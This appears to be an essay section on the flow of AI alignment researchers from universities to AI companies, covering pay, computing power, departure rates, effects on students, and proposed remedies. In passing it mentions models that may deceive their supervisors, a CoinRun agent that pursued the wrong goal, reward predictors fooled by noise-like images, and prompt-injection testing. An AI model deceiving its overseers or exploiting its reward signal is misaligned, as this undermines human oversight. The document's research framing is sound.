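In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on safety among several interacting AI systems, or on systems designed from the start to be safe, and expected companies to have little incentive to do more. At CHAI, cooperation among several agents is a main research area, and Russell describes the attempt to build provably safe AI as a major thread in the center's work. CHAI's graduates were at two of the three companies by then, but they had not brought these subjects with them on any visible scale. The companies may have done more than they published, and a count by subject does not show where the authors trained.

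Author lists give only a little evidence about whether the training shaped the later research. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had six authors, none of whom had been a doctoral student in an alignment group. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan had 30, and at least four of them had worked or studied at CHAI. But the lists do not show who proposed which part of the plan, or whether the company would have written much the same plan with four other people in their place.

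Citations have the opposite problem. They show that two papers are connected but not how much the connection mattered, and every citing paper adds one to the count, however much it relied on the earlier work. Hundreds of papers cite the 2016 paper on assistance games, and thousands cite the 2017 paper on human preferences. The 2017 paper cites the 2016 one only in passing. Toyer cites the framework Milli helped develop for combining kinds of feedback in a sentence that lists ways to tell an AI system what to do. The Minecraft assistant, by contrast, depends directly on a mathematical result by Shah and colleagues.

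It also misses influence that doesn't appear in citations. Filan's last research chapter, written with Gleave and Pavel Czempin, examines networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun, the coin-collecting game in which David Krueger's team had found an agent running past the coin. The networks did well in ordinary tests. But when the researchers repeatedly altered a normal scene to raise the predicted reward, the scene turned into what looked like random coloured dots, and the prediction rose to 1,401. A database would record Filan's citation of the paper from Krueger's team, but not the conversations in his first two years at Berkeley that he says helped him find his way into the field.

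## Why researchers leave universities and what universities still supply

Filan could have those conversations because Hadfield-Menell, Shah and others were at Berkeley in the same years. Companies now recruit such people heavily. *AI Is Speeding Up Science and Hollowing Out Universities*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), reports that a rough count by *The Atlantic* found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

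### The pay gap

The best evidence on pay comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They matched the authors of published papers to US payroll records, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including people who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Among the best-paid 1%, the difference in yearly earnings grew about fivefold (in 2015 dollars):

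| Employer | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| University | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | $1.55 million |

The industry figures leave out stock options that people had not yet used, so the true gap was probably wider.

Few researchers get an offer like that. To estimate what a more ordinary researcher gains, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for a company with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is fairer than comparing leavers with people who stayed, because everyone in the comparison was willing to change jobs. Going to a company raised earnings by 63% relative to going to another university.

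Those moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and offers have grown since. Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) that corporate researchers with doctorates can earn up to five times the average professor's $155,000. Google arranged for a graduate he had been trying to recruit to talk with its chief executive and one of its founders.

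Researchers will give up some pay for other things they value, such as the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cite evidence that company research jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it. But a job at five times a professor's salary would still pay four times as much after a 20% cut, so the freedom to publish is probably not worth enough to researchers to close a gap of that size.

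### Computing power and unreleased models

When Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to ifanr. University researchers often lack all three. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which most academic AI researchers had access to only a few GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and a large majority could not run the experiments they wanted.

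The shortage also makes it hard for professors to return to universities. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a healthy cycle in which professors go to industry, learn what works there and return to teach it. But Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to *Top US Professors Leave in Groups for AI Giants* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *The Information*. Someone used to a company's resources would have to go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

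Company staff also use models months ahead of anything the public has, according to Chandar and Frazier's *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Outside researchers may be unable to test whether the newest model deceives its supervisors until the company has released it and started on the next one. Researchers inside the company could get the same result early enough to change how the model is trained.

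Alignment theory needs much less computing power. The off-switch proofs needed no computing cluster, and the inverse reward design experiments used small maps. A student who wants to prove theorems about assistance games therefore gives up little by staying at a university, but staying is a serious disadvantage for studying hidden reasoning in the largest models.

### Who leaves

A widely repeated figure comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. According to Schneier and Sanders's summary, a model based on nearly seven million papers showed that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

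That number is easy to misread because it compares people who differ in both age and citations, and it doesn't give either group's chance of leaving. For example, if one veteran in 2,000 left each year, a rate 100 times as high would be 5%.

In their payroll study, Akcigit and colleagues found that about 3.4% of AI researchers at US universities were leaving for industry each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s. The rate was 6.6% among those under 40, and if it held, about 29% of them would leave within five years. They count anyone on a university payroll who has published a paper, so some of those who left were doctoral students who had graduated. About 70% of the people who left were still in industry five years later, which supports Gonzalez's pessimism about colleagues on leave.

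Companies find many of these people through their papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tests this with submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The study covers about 18,000 people who submitted for the first time between 2017 and 2020. Because acceptance is partly luck when papers receive similar ratings, it compares accepted and rejected authors with similar ratings, backgrounds and job histories.

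An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. After an acceptance, men became more likely to join a top company, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track university job. The six companies include Google's owner, Alphabet, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so the study misses many of the moves that matter most for alignment.

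### What happens to their research

In the payroll study, the publications of researchers who moved to companies fell by about 65% relative to those of researchers who changed universities, while their patents rose more than sixfold from a low base.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared people joining the six companies with people starting tenure-track jobs, and estimated falls of 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers after five years. They calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year. They note that the estimate would overstate the loss if people write more than usual just before moving, in the hope of being recruited, and understate it if their output would have kept rising at a university.

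The evidence on how moving to industry affects research quality is mixed. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that research tends to become less novel and less influential after a move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science. The studies cover different companies and measure influence differently, so both findings could be right. More computing power could also help someone write a highly cited paper about a large model without making the idea behind it more original.

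No study has directly tested either pattern in alignment. Dennis, Burns, Toyer and Bowman all published after joining companies, but that also makes them easy to study. A graduate who joined a safety team and stopped publishing would leave almost no public record.

### What students lose when a professor leaves

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) found 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to existing companies and 62 to start-ups. Students at the universities the professors had left founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. According to Ruff, the effect was strongest for master's and doctoral students.

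Gofman and Jin's preferred explanation is that universities that lost professors produced fewer founders because their students learned less about AI, which founders need to know. They checked whether something unrelated, such as a decline in the local economy, could have caused both the departures and the drop in founders, and thought it unlikely. The effect was clear for professors of deep learning, which is the method behind today's models and which few people could teach at the time.

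Founding a company is a poor measure of what an alignment student learns. But if the explanation is right, losing a professor should matter most in fields that very few others can teach, such as alignment. Three of the five people who started or led its main doctoral groups have taken on major work elsewhere: Bowman at Anthropic, Steinhardt at Transluce and Krueger at Evitable. Russell and Hadfield-Menell still run their groups. Dragan, who supervised students at CHAI, was splitting her week between Berkeley and Google DeepMind in 2024.

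Of the five, only Bowman went to a frontier lab. A nonprofit can also take up a professor's time, though it may give students somewhere to work.

Suppose a professor takes one new student a year and each needs six years to finish, about as long as Gleave and Toyer took, so the group has six students at any time. The table compares the next ten years if the professor stays or leaves, assuming that all six current students graduate either way.

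| What happens | New students over ten years | Doctorates finished over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The professor stays | 10 | 10 |
| The professor goes half-time and takes a student every second year | 5 | 8 |
| The professor leaves, and a successor takes students from the third year | 8 | 8 |
| The professor leaves and nobody takes over | 0 | 6 |

A student whom Dragan might have taken in the autumn of 2024 would finish in about 2030, so even in the worst case, the number of graduates doesn't fall for six years. CHAI's graduate count is therefore almost useless for measuring the effect of recent departures.

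The loss can grow after that. Five of the 20 CHAI graduates became professors. At that rate, ten fewer students would mean two or three fewer professors, each of whom could have trained ten more students in a decade. Ruff likewise says that a university loses the person who would have trained "the next ten".

This is an upper limit, because most of the ten would probably find another supervisor, and some would do just as well. Alignment loses people only if it has more good applicants than places. Open Philanthropy turned down most applicants for its 2020 fellowships, which suggests that support was scarce, though many of them may have found money elsewhere. A professor who moves to a company also keeps teaching in a way, by guiding junior colleagues and interns, as Leike and Irving guided Gleave at DeepMind.

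### Whether a doctorate is still worth the time

Students face the same choice earlier and have more to lose by waiting. Doctoral students in computing live on about $40,000 a year for up to seven years, according to Sternlicht. A student at the University of Chicago with no professional experience left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A student who turned down $700,000 a year to spend two more years finishing a thesis would give up about $1.3 million before tax. Henry Hoffman, who chairs the Chicago department, saw no reason to make students continue once they could get the job they wanted.

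The other argument for leaving is that AI models improve quickly compared with the length of a degree. A student who begins in 2026 and takes six years will finish in 2032, whereas models saturated the MMLU benchmark in about four years. A thesis question about a particular generation of models could become obsolete before the student finishes. Burns left before completing his degree.

A career in alignment also doesn't require a doctorate. Most MATS participants who answered its 2024 survey didn't have one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have often hired people without one. The ICLR study fits this too, because an accepted paper raised people's chances, and a student can write one in the second year.

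But Burns arrived with research experience in the field, whereas Gleave needed most of a year to find a direction and Toyer changed subject halfway through. Few companies would pay a newcomer to spend a year deciding what to study. Some alignment researchers still expect companies to train more of the field than universities will. Others doubt that companies are set up to train researchers from scratch.

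A doctorate makes most sense for someone who doesn't yet have a research question, who wants to work on theory, or who hopes to become a professor. It is harder to justify for someone who already has a good question and an offer to work on it with better equipment. Universities could make it easy to take a break and come back, so that students risk less by leaving. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, paused a doctorate at Cambridge to join the British government.

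### The argument over where to work

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist whose work helped create deep learning, addressed an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that company safety work isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He also admits that he ignored warnings for years because he wanted to continue work he loved, and he thinks people at the companies may be doing the same.

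Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. By Coxon's account, colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their part as safely as they could.

The letter is partly a recruitment notice. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay at a company, above all its information and resources.

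Whether he is right about a given person depends largely on who would replace them. If the company can hire someone nearly as good, it loses little when a safety researcher leaves, and the nonprofit that hires them gains a lot. If it can't, the company will probably train the same model with less checking. Many resignations at once could also make it harder for a company to hire or to claim that it takes safety seriously, but a single researcher can't count on others to follow.

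Some work also has to happen inside an AI company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy since 2019, announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. Only Anthropic can train Claude's character, though outsiders can criticize it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, also describes the years at Open Philanthropy as a better version of the philosophical career he had once imagined, with fewer of academia's constraints. Open Philanthropy, a funder, gave him the place for slow thinking about difficult questions that universities are supposed to provide.

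The companies are also recruiting for safety work far outside the alignment groups. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas chose to stay in academia. They write that friends and colleagues have left both universities for AI companies, and that expertise is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower". They worry that society will lose the people it needs to govern what the companies build. A legislator who wants to know whether a company's safety claims are sound should be able to ask someone who doesn't work for an AI company.

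This argument is about the whole supply of experts, so it doesn't imply that every individual should stay. The thousandth safety researcher at a company probably adds less than the only alignment professor in a department. The argument applies equally to government and nonprofits. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left Google DeepMind for the British institute, where he can test companies' models and help decide which outside research gets funded.

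### What universities supply that others supply less

Independent criticism is the service people most often say universities provide. The 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, for example, was written by researchers outside the frontier labs. Company researchers also publish criticism, including a critique of Burns's method by Shah's team and one of Anthropic's own model by Bowman's team.

A tenured professor can usually publish an embarrassing result about a company's product, which the company could withhold if its own researchers had found it. Tiku reports that some observers also worry that corporate backing may distort how economists hired by AI companies approach their research.

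Universities aren't free of commercial pressure either. Google works with the University of Chicago on trustworthy AI, and Microsoft gave money to the NYU group. Nonprofits such as Transluce can be just as independent as a university, but most nonprofit salaries depend on renewing a grant, and a professor's doesn't.

The case for university research is stronger for theory that has no product in view. Companies have made little visible use of assistance games for a decade, but researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Princeton have kept developing them. By mid-2024 the leading companies had published little or nothing on designing systems to be safe from the start. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that academic laboratories are among the few places exploring alternatives to today's language models. Those alternatives will be needed if language models stop improving or prove impossible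 to make safe.

This freedom also produces a lot of theory that nobody uses, as Chan thinks happened with assistance games. LawZero may offer some competition, since its aim is close to CHAI's and it has more money than any university alignment group has received.

Open publication is easier to measure, and in both large studies it fell when researchers moved to companies. Open publication matters in alignment partly because anyone can use public artefacts such as Tensor Trust, StrongREJECT and AgentDojo. Companies publish useful artefacts too, but they have little reason to release a test on which their own model does badly.

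Universities face the least competition in training new teachers. Fellowships such as MATS can give someone a first project and an introduction to the field, but they don't award the doctorates that universities almost always require of professors, and they draw many of their mentors from universities and companies. If the doctoral groups shrank, the fellowships could keep producing junior researchers for years while the number of people qualified to supervise a thesis slowly fell.

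### Remedies and the evidence for them

Promptly replacing professors who leave is the response with the best evidence. When a university hired someone with similar credentials after an AI professor left, the departure had no measurable effect on students' start-ups, according to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an account of Gofman's research. Johns Hopkins University is planning on a much larger scale, with more than 100 new professors and 750 doctoral students in engineering and data science.

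Alignment researchers are harder to replace because there are so few candidates. NYU has partly managed it, since He He and Mengye Ren were still leading the alignment group in July 2026. A department without such colleagues would have to recruit from companies and nonprofits, or from other universities, which would then have the same vacancy.

Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* reports that, in Gofman's follow-up research, students had worse outcomes when professors kept a university affiliation while working in industry than when professors left completely. It attributes this partly to distraction from teaching. Another likely reason is that a university can't easily hire a successor for a post that somebody still holds. This finding counts against joint posts as a compromise, although the table above makes them look better than a departure that nobody fills.

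The finding concerns start-ups, and a supervisor's joint post could still help an alignment student by giving them access to a company's models. But the finding is a good reason to limit such posts. A university could set a date by which the professor must return or resign, and appoint a second supervisor for each student in the meantime. Professors disagree about whether companies still offer joint posts as often. Bari told Sternlicht that they have become less common because companies now pay millions for full-time commitment.

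Schneier and Sanders advise universities not to compete on salary. They would raise the pay of students and postdocs, limit the growth of professors' pay, and give credit towards promotion for advising governments and maintaining public software. Higher stipends would help people who want to stay but can't afford to, though they would do little to keep a student with an offer from ByteDance. Limiting the growth of professors' pay could also speed up the departures it is meant to offset.

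Public computing power would address a complaint that professors make, and it can be cheap by company standards. Good Ventures' grant for one Berkeley professor's computing comes to about $860,000 a year, less than half of what a top industry researcher earned in 2021. Schneier and Sanders point to Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. Its code, weights and training data are all public, so researchers can trace its behaviour back to the training data, which most companies' models don't allow.

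Apertus is evidence that public computing can produce a useful model, but not that public computing keeps people at universities. Its makers never meant it to compete with the frontier labs. A professor who wants to study the most capable models would still need a company's permission.

Guaranteed access for outside researchers would deal with that more directly. Transluce's test of o3 and the American institute's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both show that outsiders find problems when companies give them access. Companies now mostly decide who gets access, and they could choose friendlier testers next time. A guarantee would need to protect researchers who publish unfavorable results.

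It would also have to specify the kind of access. A researcher can test whether a model gives in to prompt injection just by sending it messages. Burns's method needed access to the model's activations, and the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge needed to retrain the model. Companies have good reasons to refuse outsiders a copy of their most valuable model, but they could let researchers run such experiments under supervision on company computers.
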